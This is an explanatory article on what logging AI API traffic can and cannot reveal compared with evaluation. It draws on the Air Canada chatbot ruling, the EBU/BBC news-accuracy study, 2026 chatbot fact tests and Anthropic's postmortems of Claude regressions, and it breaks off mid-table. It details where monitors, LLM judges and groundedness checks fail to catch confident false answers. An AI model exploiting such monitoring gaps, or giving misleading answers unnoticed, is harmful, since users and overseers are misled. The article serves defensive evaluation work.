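# What monitoring API traffic can and cannot show about the quality and safety of an AI system

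## What an API traffic monitor records and what a model evaluation measures

Application-layer monitoring inspects the requests to an AI system and its responses while the system is in use, at the level of the application or its API (the interface through which one program calls another). Evaluation runs the system on chosen inputs and scores its outputs against a stated standard. Monitoring often takes place at an API gateway, a server through which all calls to a model pass, and which can log, limit, block or alter them. From the gateway's log, a company can work out who used which model, when, at what cost and what text was exchanged. The log alone does not show whether the answers were true, fair or safe, a question central to several disputes and failures between 2024 and 2026, from Air Canada's chatbot to the breach of Hugging Face by AI agents.

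### One call in the log

Take an invented example. A shop gives refunds on goods that customers send back within 30 days of delivery. The support assistant on its website runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text one fragment at a time. Before each answer, other software searches the shop's help pages and pastes the closest matches into the prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A customer writes that her headphones arrived 40 days ago and asks whether she can still return them. The assistant answers that she can, since the shop refunds any item within 60 days, and that the money will reach her card in five working days. The answer is courteous, fluent and false. The log entry looks like this:

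| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | chat | The kind of call |
| Model requested; model that answered | support-1; support-1-0814 | The general name, then the exact version |
| Conversation ID | conv_40d7 | Ties together the messages of one session |
| Input and output tokens | 1,240; 46 | Length in tokens, the text fragments by which providers bill |
| Finish reason | stop | The answer came to its own end, short of the length limit |
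| Error type | (empty) | Holds a value only when the call fails |
| Retrieved documents | returns-2023, 0.91; returns-2026, 0.88 | Help pages with their relevance scores |
| HTTP status | 200 | The web's code for a successful request |
| Latency | 1.3 seconds | Normal for this assistant |
| Format check | passed | The website can display the answer |
| Personal-data scan | nothing found | No card number, address or the like |

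The first seven rows follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard from an open-source project that maintains common formats for operational data. Each step of the work gets its own timed entry, called a span. The linked record of all the steps behind one answer (prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and replies) is called a trace. The gateway adds the last four rows, including HTTP status, which has no field of its own in the conventions. The conventions do have an error field, which a program fills with a value such as "timeout" or "500" only when the operation ends in an error. An operation that returns a false answer still ends normally, so the field stays empty.

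The row of retrieved documents contains the cause of the mistake but does not flag it. The search ranked an old returns page from 2023 slightly above the current page, and the model summarised the old page faithfully. The scores of 0.91 and 0.88 measure how well each page matched the question, not whether it is still in force, so an engineer who did not already know the shop's policy could easily miss the problem.

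More importantly, the table does not contain the customer's question or the assistant's answer. OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend leaving out instructions, user messages and model outputs by default because they are sensitive and often large. Capturing them raises storage costs and regulatory issues, and fewer people should be able to read customers' words than error counts. An operator who opts in can write the text into the spans or keep it in a separate store with its own access controls, which the conventions recommend for production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic. Under the default, the log does not contain the sentence about 60 days. Software engineers call this kind of failure silent because it harms users without causing an explicit software error.

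Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, lists fifteen ways applications built on language models fail, several of them silent. Fabricated statements pass from one component to the next without an error signal, and an output can be valid in form and still break a business rule, as the refund answer does. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes 53% of verifiable public incidents as silent failures. That figure can only include incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so it is a poor guide to the total number of silent failures. The same paper points out that standard software monitoring tools (error-rate thresholds, latency percentiles and availability probes) all measure whether a response arrived.

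### Four depths of inspection

An operator can examine this traffic at four levels of detail, each costing more than the last and requiring more access to what people wrote.

Telemetry, the shallowest kind of record, contains operational data on each call, such as time, latency, status code, token counts, cost and model name. A month of telemetry gives an inventory of the models in use, and the access keys at the gateway show which teams and people called them. Telemetry also shows the cost of each call. At an assumed $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the refund answer cost about 0.3 cents. Because the record includes the exact version of the model that answered, engineers can date a change of model and look for problems that began the same day. However, the inventory may name the wrong provider. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider's name reflects the recording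 software's best knowledge, since many services accept calls in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models. All the telemetry readings for the refund call are normal and accurate.

Pattern matching applies fixed rules to the text itself. A rule can search for strings that look like card numbers or passwords, check that an answer meant for another program has the right structure, or block a list of words. This suits data leaks and format errors because both can be detected in the text. Pattern matching can check whether an answer is true only if someone has written the correct fact into a rule. The shop could block every answer that puts a number of days other than 30 next to the word "refund", and that rule would have stopped the false answer. But it would miss "two months", and it would block correct answers once the shop changed its refund period.

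At the third depth, another model scores the text. A safety filter, also called a guardrail, is a classifier in the request path that scores text for forbidden content and can block it. An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's outputs for qualities such as relevance, politeness, or agreement with a source. A safety filter would correctly pass the refund answer, which contains nothing dangerous. A judge rating helpfulness would probably score it highly, and a judge checking it against the top retrieved page would pass it because the two agree. A judge can detect the error only if the operator has put the current policy in its prompt.

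Scoring methods that take less compute have a similar weakness. One common method turns two texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how close they lie. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) cautions that such similarity can miss numerical correctness. For example, an answer promising 60 days is very similar to one promising 30. The paper proposes collecting trace signals that take little compute on every run, adding measures of meaning, and using an LLM judge only for a selection of runs. Its trial was small, with one agent setup on one snapshot of a public benchmark. It checked 10 traces for whether the evidence supported the answer and 30 for whether the answer was correct.

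How far to trust an LLM judge has to be measured. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a long-running record of silent failures in one production system, cites research in which strong LLM judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on open-ended answers. Agreement with preferences is a weaker standard than accuracy, since people may well prefer a confident answer about a 60-day refund to an honest refusal. The same paper describes a daily LLM reviewer that its team ran over the previous day's outputs. The reviewer found real faults, including a fabrication, but it also had bugs, one of which made it report a truncation in the text that had never occurred. Trust also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that have the property being looked for. Where false answers are rare, even an accurate judge can raise mostly false alarms, so sampling and correcting judge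 scores need a method of their own.

Human labelling of a sample is the deepest inspection. A member of staff reads each sampled conversation beside the policy in force and marks the answer true or false. The marks supply ground truth, which is the correct answer or label, established independently of the model's output. From a random sample, the shop can estimate what share of the assistant's answers were false last month, which no shallower inspection can do alone. In the system that *When Errors Become Narratives* describes, 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks passed during most of the silent failures, and the most productive way to detect failures was for a person to look at the product as a user would. *When Errors Become Narratives* concedes that the comparison is partly circular, because the failures it collected were ones the tests had missed. The case still shows that many automatic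 checks can keep passing for as long as a fault lasts.

Monitoring becomes a form of evaluation at the third depth, when a classifier or judge scores live outputs against a stated standard. What it then measures depends on the standard and on how well the scorer applies it. Telemetry and pattern matching are not evaluation, except where a rule contains the right answer, as the 30-day rule does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* make the same distinction by defining a separate entry for an evaluation result, with fields for the name of the measure, a score, a label and an explanation. A program can attach this entry to the response being evaluated, but the entry exists only if somebody runs an evaluator. The meaning of the score also comes from outside the log. The conventions note that a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one evaluation system and "not relevant"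 in another. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organisations have reliable ways to assess output quality in production beyond basic error rates and latency.

### The parts of an evaluation

A model evaluation runs a model repeatedly on chosen inputs. It then uses a stated scoring rule to compare each output with the ground truth for its input.

For the shop, this takes about a day. Staff write fifty questions about returns, including awkward cases such as sale items, gifts, opened packaging and day 31, and write the correct answer to each from the current policy. The scoring rule might count an answer as correct if it gives the right decision and the right number of days, regardless of tone. The assistant answers every question ten times, giving 500 scored answers, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Vinay cites work in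 which outputs on multi-step reasoning tasks diverged by more than 20–30% between runs, and criticises benchmarks that measure accuracy on a fixed test set without testing whether results hold across repeated runs, rephrased prompts or time. If the assistant answers a question correctly seven times in ten, about three in ten customers who ask it will get a wrong answer, and a single test run has a 70% chance of missing the problem.

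An evaluation can test the model alone or the whole system, and the results can differ. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a function with parameters learned from data, and a machine learning system as the larger arrangement that makes the model useful, made up of data sources, serving software, the application, and the people who run it. A system evaluation therefore runs the same test on the whole product, with the model, instructions, settings, retrieved data and tools that customers get. In the refund case, the two evaluations would give opposite results. The model correctly summarised the page it was given, so it would pass a test of reading comprehension. The error came from the search, which retrieved an old page, and only a test of the complete assistant would reveal it.

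The system also includes the harness, the software around a model that builds its prompts, keeps its history and runs its tools. A change to the harness can cause a regression (a loss of quality after a change to the model or the product around it) while the model's name in the log stays the same. Evaluation suits the search for regressions because the inputs stay the same. The shop can ask Monday's version and Tuesday's version the same fifty questions and attribute a clear difference in the scores to the change.

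An evaluation is limited by the questions its writers think of. The fifty questions reflect what staff expect customers to ask, but real customers write in other languages, paste in half an email, or ask about a refund in the middle of a complaint about delivery. Vinay warns that early tests under controlled prompts often mask instability that appears later in use. The log is useful for more than alarms because it holds the questions customers actually asked. An evaluation built from those questions, with correct answers added by hand, comes much closer to the work the assistant does.

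### What a traffic record lacks

Even if the shop opted in to everything and kept every word of every conversation, it would still lack an outside reference, a comparison case, and the inputs it has not yet received.

The outside reference is the current returns policy, which is in a document that the shop's managers control. The traffic does not show that the page from 2023 is obsolete. Sometimes the error comes to light later, when the customer sends back the headphones, is refused a refund and complains. By then weeks may have passed, the complaint is in another database, and the customers who gave up without complaining have left no record. Naveed and colleagues count 15 sources that report this difficulty, with labels that arrive late or never, or that disappear because someone acted on the prediction. Monitors therefore rely on substitutes such as shifts in the distribution of inputs,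 threshold violations and evaluator scores. Inputs can shift without the answers getting worse, and an assistant that gave the same false refund answer every day from launch would produce steady traffic.

A log records the answer a customer received, but not the answer last month's version would have given her, or the one she would have received under a different name or in worse English. Questions about decline and discrimination require comparing her answer with those others. Comparing this week's average with last week's is a poor substitute, because the customers and their questions changed too. An operator can make a proper comparison on live traffic with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users a changed version and compares their behaviour with that of other users. But because the test measures behaviour, the version that promises 60 days may win if it produces happier customers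 and shorter chats.

A monitor records only the inputs people have already sent, while an evaluator can write inputs in advance. In September, for example, an evaluator can test questions about Christmas gifts that are not yet in the log, or try to trick the assistant into revealing another customer's order before any user does. A log with no incidents is weak evidence of safety mainly because users may not yet have sent the inputs that would make the system fail. The difference between monitoring and evaluation is large for rare and severe harms, since the first informative entry in the log is the harm itself.

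### The published evidence on production monitoring

Naveed and colleagues set out to establish what is known about monitoring machine learning systems after release. Their review, a manuscript for a software-engineering journal, covers 94 sources: 37 academic publications and 57 items of what librarians call gray literature, such as preprints, company pages and tool documentation. They sort the things that a monitor can watch into five layers of the system:

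- preprocessing, where software takes in and prepares data before the model runs;
- inference, the path from prepared input to output, with the model itself;
- the agentic layer, meaning planning, memory and tool use in systems that work over many steps;
- serving infrastructure, the computers, storage and networks underneath;
- the application and business layer, where people act on the outputs.

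The shop's mistake crosses three of these layers. The obsolete page entered through preprocessing, where a freshness check might have stopped it. The false sentence appeared at inference, and the harm occurred in the application layer, at the returns desk. A gateway sits on the inference path, so its log covers only the second of these stages. Most monitoring in the review also concentrates on inference. No source covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. Consistent with this, the difficulty that sources report most often, in 31 cases, is tracing a fault to its origin across interacting components.

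The review also asks how anybody knows that the monitors work. Of the 94 sources, 16 are studies of practitioners and offer no tool to test. Among the remaining 78, which each present a monitoring approach or tool, the evidence is as follows:

| Evidence that the monitor works | Sources | Share of 78 |
|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 | 58% |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 | 31% |
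| Evaluation in live production | 9 | 12% |

The 24 sources in the middle row rely mostly on fixed datasets, public or private, plus two user studies. Eight of the nine live evaluations come from academic publications, while 42 of the 45 sources without any evaluation are gray literature.

These counts describe published evidence and are a weaker guide to how well the tools perform. Thirty-nine of the 94 sources are tool websites, which are unlikely to report controlled trials, and a vendor may have tested its product without publishing the results. The review also excluded work whose only evidence came from benchmarks or simulations with no sign of real deployment. Including that work would have made the middle row larger. These caveats do not make up for the low count in the bottom row. The review found only nine attempts to test whether a monitor finds real faults in a running system,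 which is what matters to a buyer.

The evidence on monitoring generative AI is even weaker. Of the 50 sources in the review that cover it, 46 are gray literature and 33 are tool websites. Naveed and colleagues identify LLM judges as a particular gap, since their agreement with users and experts, and their reliability across models and changing conditions, remain weakly tested. Vendors mostly publish figures on scale. One platform claims more than 4,000 teams as users, and another reports having monitored over 10 billion model outputs. A buyer cannot learn from either figure how many outputs were wrong, or how many of the wrong ones the monitor flagged.

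## Factual accuracy: the Air Canada chatbot and the European broadcasters' test of AI assistants

Air Canada's chatbot made a mistake like the invented shop's. On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and the same day Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight there from Vancouver. Airlines often sell reduced "bereavement fares" to people who travel because of a death in the family, and Moffatt asked the website's support chatbot about them. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", according to a screenshot reproduced in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's own page, where the policy did not allow customers to claim the fare after the trip.

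Moffatt relied on the reply and bought a ticket to Toronto for 794.98 Canadian dollars and, a few days later, a ticket back for $845.38. An Air Canada agent had said by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the reduction on November 17, exchanged emails with the airline over the winter, and sent it the screenshot on February 5, 2023. Three days later an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. They still could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt, without a lawyer, took the claim to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

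Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who heard the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The airline also argued that the correct information was available elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that it had not explained why customers should trust one part of the site more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. On February 14, 2024, he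 ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

The screenshot of the chat proved what the chatbot had told Moffatt, and the airline did not contest it. But anyone reading only the screenshot would see a courteous, specific answer with a working link. To find the error, they would have to compare the answer with the airline's bereavement page, and also know that staff followed the page. If staff had been paying refunds requested within 90 days of purchase, the chatbot would have been right and the page out of date.

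Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular. But the airline could have found the error before any customer did. The chatbot's answer and the page it linked to were both on the airline's website, and an employee who asked about claims after travel and then opened the link would have seen the contradiction. Once someone has found such an error, the traffic record becomes useful again, because the airline could search old conversations for the 90-day promise and count how many other people had received it.

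### Twenty-two broadcasters rate the news

Moffatt's screenshot proves that one answer was false. Finding out how often an assistant gives false answers requires checking a large set of its answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, did this with the BBC and published the results in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity.

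The organisers drew up a long list of questions that audiences had typed into search engines. They cut it to 30 by choosing the questions on which the most broadcasters had published something an assistant could use. Some were factual ("Who is the Pope?") and others called for judgement ("Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?"). The organisers did not choose questions for their difficulty or try to trick the assistants. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free version of each assistant, in a new chat every time, and asked it to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. One broadcaster, Finland's Yle, ran the questions in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of 30 questions for four assistants, or 2,760 possible answers, of which the broadcasters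 rated 2,709.

The 271 journalists who rated the answers did not know which assistant had written each one. They judged accuracy, sourcing (whether the cited sources supported the assistant's claims), the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (adding a point of view that the cited source did not express), and whether the answer had enough context for a non-expert. For each criterion they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". A significant accuracy issue was one that could materially mislead the reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

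They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor issue in 81%. The shares with significant issues differ greatly between assistants:

| Assistant | Answers rated | Any criterion | Factual accuracy | Sourcing | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 20% | 24% | 10% |
| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 14% | 72% | 13% |
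| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 16% | 15% | 10% |
| All four | 2,709 | 45% | 17% | 31% | 14% |

The accuracy and context columns are calculated from the raw counts. The accuracy column excludes misquotation. Including it raises the overall figure to 20% and puts all four assistants between 18% and 22%.

Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual errors and by far the highest rate of sourcing problems. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it attributed its information to Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of it. An automatic rule at a gateway could count answers with no link, which were part of Gemini's problem, but it could not detect that a link leads to the wrong video. About a third of the other three assistants' answers had a significant issue, so Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure.

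Outdated information was one of the most common factual errors. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death. Not counting sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of those about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. An overall error rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. Because so many broadcasters had to coordinate, the organisers fixed the questions well in advance and included few breaking stories, which probably made the assistants look better than they would in ordinary use.

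Other features of the study may have pushed the figures the other way. The raters worked for broadcasters whose reporting the assistants were using, and the EBU (2025) and its members were pressing regulators to act against AI companies at the time. Hiding the assistants' names kept raters from favouring one company, but they could still have been harsh on all of them. However, project teams checked every significant issue for evidence, which should have removed the weakest accusations.

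The results describe the free products of mid-2025, and the BBC's data suggest that such products were improving. The share of responses with a significant issue fell from 51% in its first round, which used answers from December 2024, to 37% in its second. The share with accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and did not fall at all for ChatGPT and Perplexity. The comparison is rough because one round had 362 answers and the other 237, and the BBC used some paid versions in the first.

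### Error rates in 2026

When the EBU published the study, it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures when reporting on an EBU event in Geneva. By then other organisations had begun testing newer versions of the assistants.

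The British fact-checking charity Full Fact came closest to continuous measurement. For ten weeks from mid-July 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day, and published the results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. According to a Turkish news report on the findings, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established falsehoods, but their answers could change from day to day. Asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. On September 15, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A test on a single day would have missed some of these errors.

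Ahead of the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) tested seven chatbots and search tools on real voter questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. Answers about how and when to vote were worse, with 13.9% outdated or inaccurate. Accuracy varied more by product than by question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

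Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had done part of its research through the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The objection rests on the difference between evaluating a model and evaluating a system. A model accessed through the API may lack the instructions and tools of the public website, so its error rate may differ from the one voters encounter. IFPG replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against those on the web interface and found them comparable. This was the right check, though it was internal.

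Other tests produced very different figures:

- In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims then circulating online. According to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.
- In a study published in May 2026 by Forum AI, a startup, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, as The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reported. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers.
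- That August, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives to chatbots and search engines. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", in the words of the headline of NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

These figures can't be compared to show a trend. NewsGuard started from claims it knew to be false, while IFPG used questions from voters, most of whom were not repeating propaganda. Forum AI counted any factual error its model detected, while IFPG's 5.1% covers only clear errors. In all the tests, errors were still common enough in 2026 to matter on questions with a deadline or a changing answer. An operator who wants to know its assistant's error rate will have to measure it on its own questions.

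### Checking an answer against a document

Journalists are too expensive to read every answer, so many operators use a groundedness check, an automatic comparison between an answer and the documents it is supposed to rest on. A typical check has four steps:

1. Software splits the answer into separate claims. The shop assistant's answer contains three: the customer can still return the headphones, the shop refunds any item within 60 days, and the money arrives in five working days.
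2. For each claim, the software finds the most relevant passages in the retrieved or cited documents.
3. An LLM judge or a smaller classifier decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do not mention it.
4. The software combines these labels into a score, often the share of claims with support, and flags or blocks answers below a chosen threshold.

This procedure would probably have caught the error in Moffatt's chat if it had used the linked bereavement page as the source, because the chatbot's reply explicitly contradicts the page.

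Each step can also go wrong. Splitting a sentence can separate a condition from the promise it limits. The search can miss the passage that contradicts a claim. An answer with nine true but trivial claims and one false deadline scores 90%, and may pass. Small error rates per claim also add up over a long answer. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and these errors are independent, the chance that a fully supported answer with ten claims gets at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

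Checking claims is hard for language models, even when the claims don't come from their own answers. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions asked 15 models to predict the ratings that professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact, an American organisation, had given to more than 6,000 political claims. The models did poorly, but did better when given selected evidence (Stanford, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*). The task was harder than a groundedness check because the models had to choose among six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The improvement supports the design of groundedness checks, which supply the evidence, but does not show how often an operator's own checker is wrong. To estimate that, staff have to label a sample of claims by hand. The worked programme later on shows how to use those labels to correct the checker's scores.

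Even a perfect groundedness checker would measure whether sources support an answer, not whether the answer is true. The EBU and BBC's sourcing criterion amounts to a groundedness check by hand, and their counts show how much support and accuracy can differ. The journalists found significant sourcing issues in 483 of Gemini's answers and significant factual errors in only 94, so at least 389 of the answers with sourcing issues had no significant factual error. An operator who treated every sourcing failure as a significant factual error would be wrong at least four times in five. Copilot had more answers with significant factual errors (124) than with significant sourcing issues (104). At least 20 of its seriously inaccurate answers therefore had no significant sourcing issue, and a checker that flagged only those issues would have missed them.

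Sometimes this happens because the source is out of date. When asked about bird flu, Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The shop assistant's 60-day promise had the same problem, because it matched the returns page from 2023. Careful documents can also contain mistakes. The tribunal in *Moffatt* listed the tickets at $794.98 and $845.38, which add up to $1,640.36, but gave the total Moffatt had paid as $1,630.36. An assistant that repeated the tribunal's total would match its source but be wrong by $10.

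Calculations and omissions are also hard to check. In Full Fact's test, Gemini took an official count of migrants who had crossed the Channel in small boats by August 1, subtracted the arrivals for July, and presented the result, 12,210, as the total for the first half of 2026. The subtraction was correct, but the answer wrongly included arrivals on August 1. A checker that looks for the figure in the documents will not find it, but it would not find a correctly calculated figure either. A checker that tests an answer's claims one at a time cannot detect a missing claim.

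The European news project ChatEurope had problems with both omissions and ageing sources. Its chatbot answers questions on EU affairs using only a curated collection of its media partners' articles, and links to them. In a review of the first 16 months, during which users sent almost 89,700 messages, ChatEurope (2026) concludes that the approach works as long as the articles contain the answer. The team started with the fastest available language model, but its answers left out details from the articles, so they switched to a slower model that did better. They also found that the collection had to be large and constantly updated, and that vague questions were more likely to bring up articles from the wrong period.

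An operator can reduce the risk by removing old pages from the search index, or by giving each page an expiry date and having the checker reject expired sources. Somebody still has to know that the policy has changed and enter the new date.

### Whether customers would notice

An operator that relies on customer complaints to find false answers may learn of them late or not at all. Moffatt did complain, and the airline noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but the screenshot reached the airline 86 days after the chat. It arrived only because Moffatt had kept it, had money at stake and persisted through months of emails.

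People rarely check what a chatbot tells them against its sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that, in the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, only 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, against 19% for search engines. The chatbot figure is a share of all respondents, many of whom never use chatbots for news, so it probably understates how often users check. Among those who do use them for news, 44% said they trusted the news they got this way. The EBU and BBC cite research in which only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true.

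This evidence is indirect, since a reader may spot an error without clicking on anything. Most people who followed the news in May 2025 would have known that Pope Francis was dead, but few would have known the death toll in Myanmar. The tone of the answers gives little warning of errors, because the chatbots in Full Fact's test stated outdated facts as confidently as current ones. In Forum AI's study, the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. User ratings, which the GPT-4o case covers in detail, also depend on users noticing errors.

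People discover some errors too late to correct them. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. A voter who relied on them might learn of the mistake only after the real deadline had passed, and might never connect it with the chatbot.

People are also more likely to complain when a chatbot wrongly promises them something than when it wrongly says they can't have something they are entitled to. Moffatt complained because the chatbot had promised a refund that the airline then refused. If the chatbot had wrongly said that Air Canada offered no bereavement fares, Moffatt might have paid full price or stayed at home, with no reason to complain.

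## Quality regressions: Claude in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026

Moffatt could prove Air Canada's error with a screenshot and one web page. A regression is harder to prove, because any single answer may look acceptable even as the share of poor ones rises. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two regressions in its products, one in August and September 2025 and one in March and April 2026. Both times, users complained before Anthropic's tests had found the cause.

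### Three faults in the systems that run Claude

In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from ordinary complaints, and it began investigating only late in the month, after they had become more frequent. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on September 17, it attributed the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and sells access through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so requests for the same model can run on different combinations of hardware and software.

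The earliest fault was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4, a mid-sized Claude model, with a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of one million tokens, and had configured some servers for it. From August 5, its software sent some ordinary short requests, 0.8% of all Sonnet 4 requests, to those servers, where the answers were worse. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests over servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

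Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. One user could therefore have a bad conversation from start to finish while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Customers who bought Claude through Amazon were much less exposed, with misrouting peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and those who bought it through Google were hardly exposed at all.

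On August 25, Anthropic introduced a second fault by misconfiguring its servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never fit the context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might have an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The remaining fault lay in how the software chooses each token. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random from the likeliest, which it must first rank. On TPUs, many chips share this ranking. The fault developed over nine months:

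1. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU software sometimes lost the most probable token altogether. Some steps of the ranking used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could disagree about which token came top. The engineers added a workaround.
2. On August 26, 2025, they deployed a rewrite that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary.
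3. The workaround had also been hiding an error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. A fast, approximate method of finding the likeliest tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together.

The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the error could appear or disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the error on Haiku 3.5, a small model, and thought it had probably affected Opus 3. Its engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too.

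A customer's telemetry for any of these requests would probably have looked like the record of the shop's refund call, with a normal status code and the right model name. Only the corrupted output contained something a simple rule could detect, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Customers have no record of which group of servers handled each request, and that is where the misrouting showed. Anthropic must have had such a record, since it could later count the misrouted share, but its engineers first had to suspect that the type of server mattered.

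### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks by engineers, and releases it to a small group first. It says these steps missed the decline because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still complete the task, and because the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

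Random variation in benchmark scores can hide a fault that affects few requests, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally answers 80% of a 1,000-question benchmark correctly, but only 50% when requests are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.24 points, while two runs of the same test can differ by up to about 3.5 points by chance. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the expected loss would be 4.8 points. That would be enough to notice, but only if the benchmark ran during the peak and its questions went through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has promised more sensitive evaluations, which it will run continuously on its production systems.

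Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so they could not examine the problem cases they needed to reproduce the bugs. Any operator that keeps message text out of its logs, as OpenTelemetry recommends by default, faces the same difficulty. Privacy is a good reason to accept this difficulty, but the operator then depends more on what users choose to send in. Users' examples of specific changes helped Anthropic isolate the faults.

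The complaints as a whole also looked like random inconsistency, because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routine routing change.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The 2026 problems came from the harness, the Claude Code program that runs on the user's computer and sends requests to the API. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on April 23, 2026, after about a month of complaints, traced the problems to three product changes. The API was unaffected.

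| Change | In force | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper, faster return to old sessions | Deletion repeated on every later turn |
| Length limits added to the instructions | April 16 to 20 | Less wordy answers | 3% drop on one evaluation |

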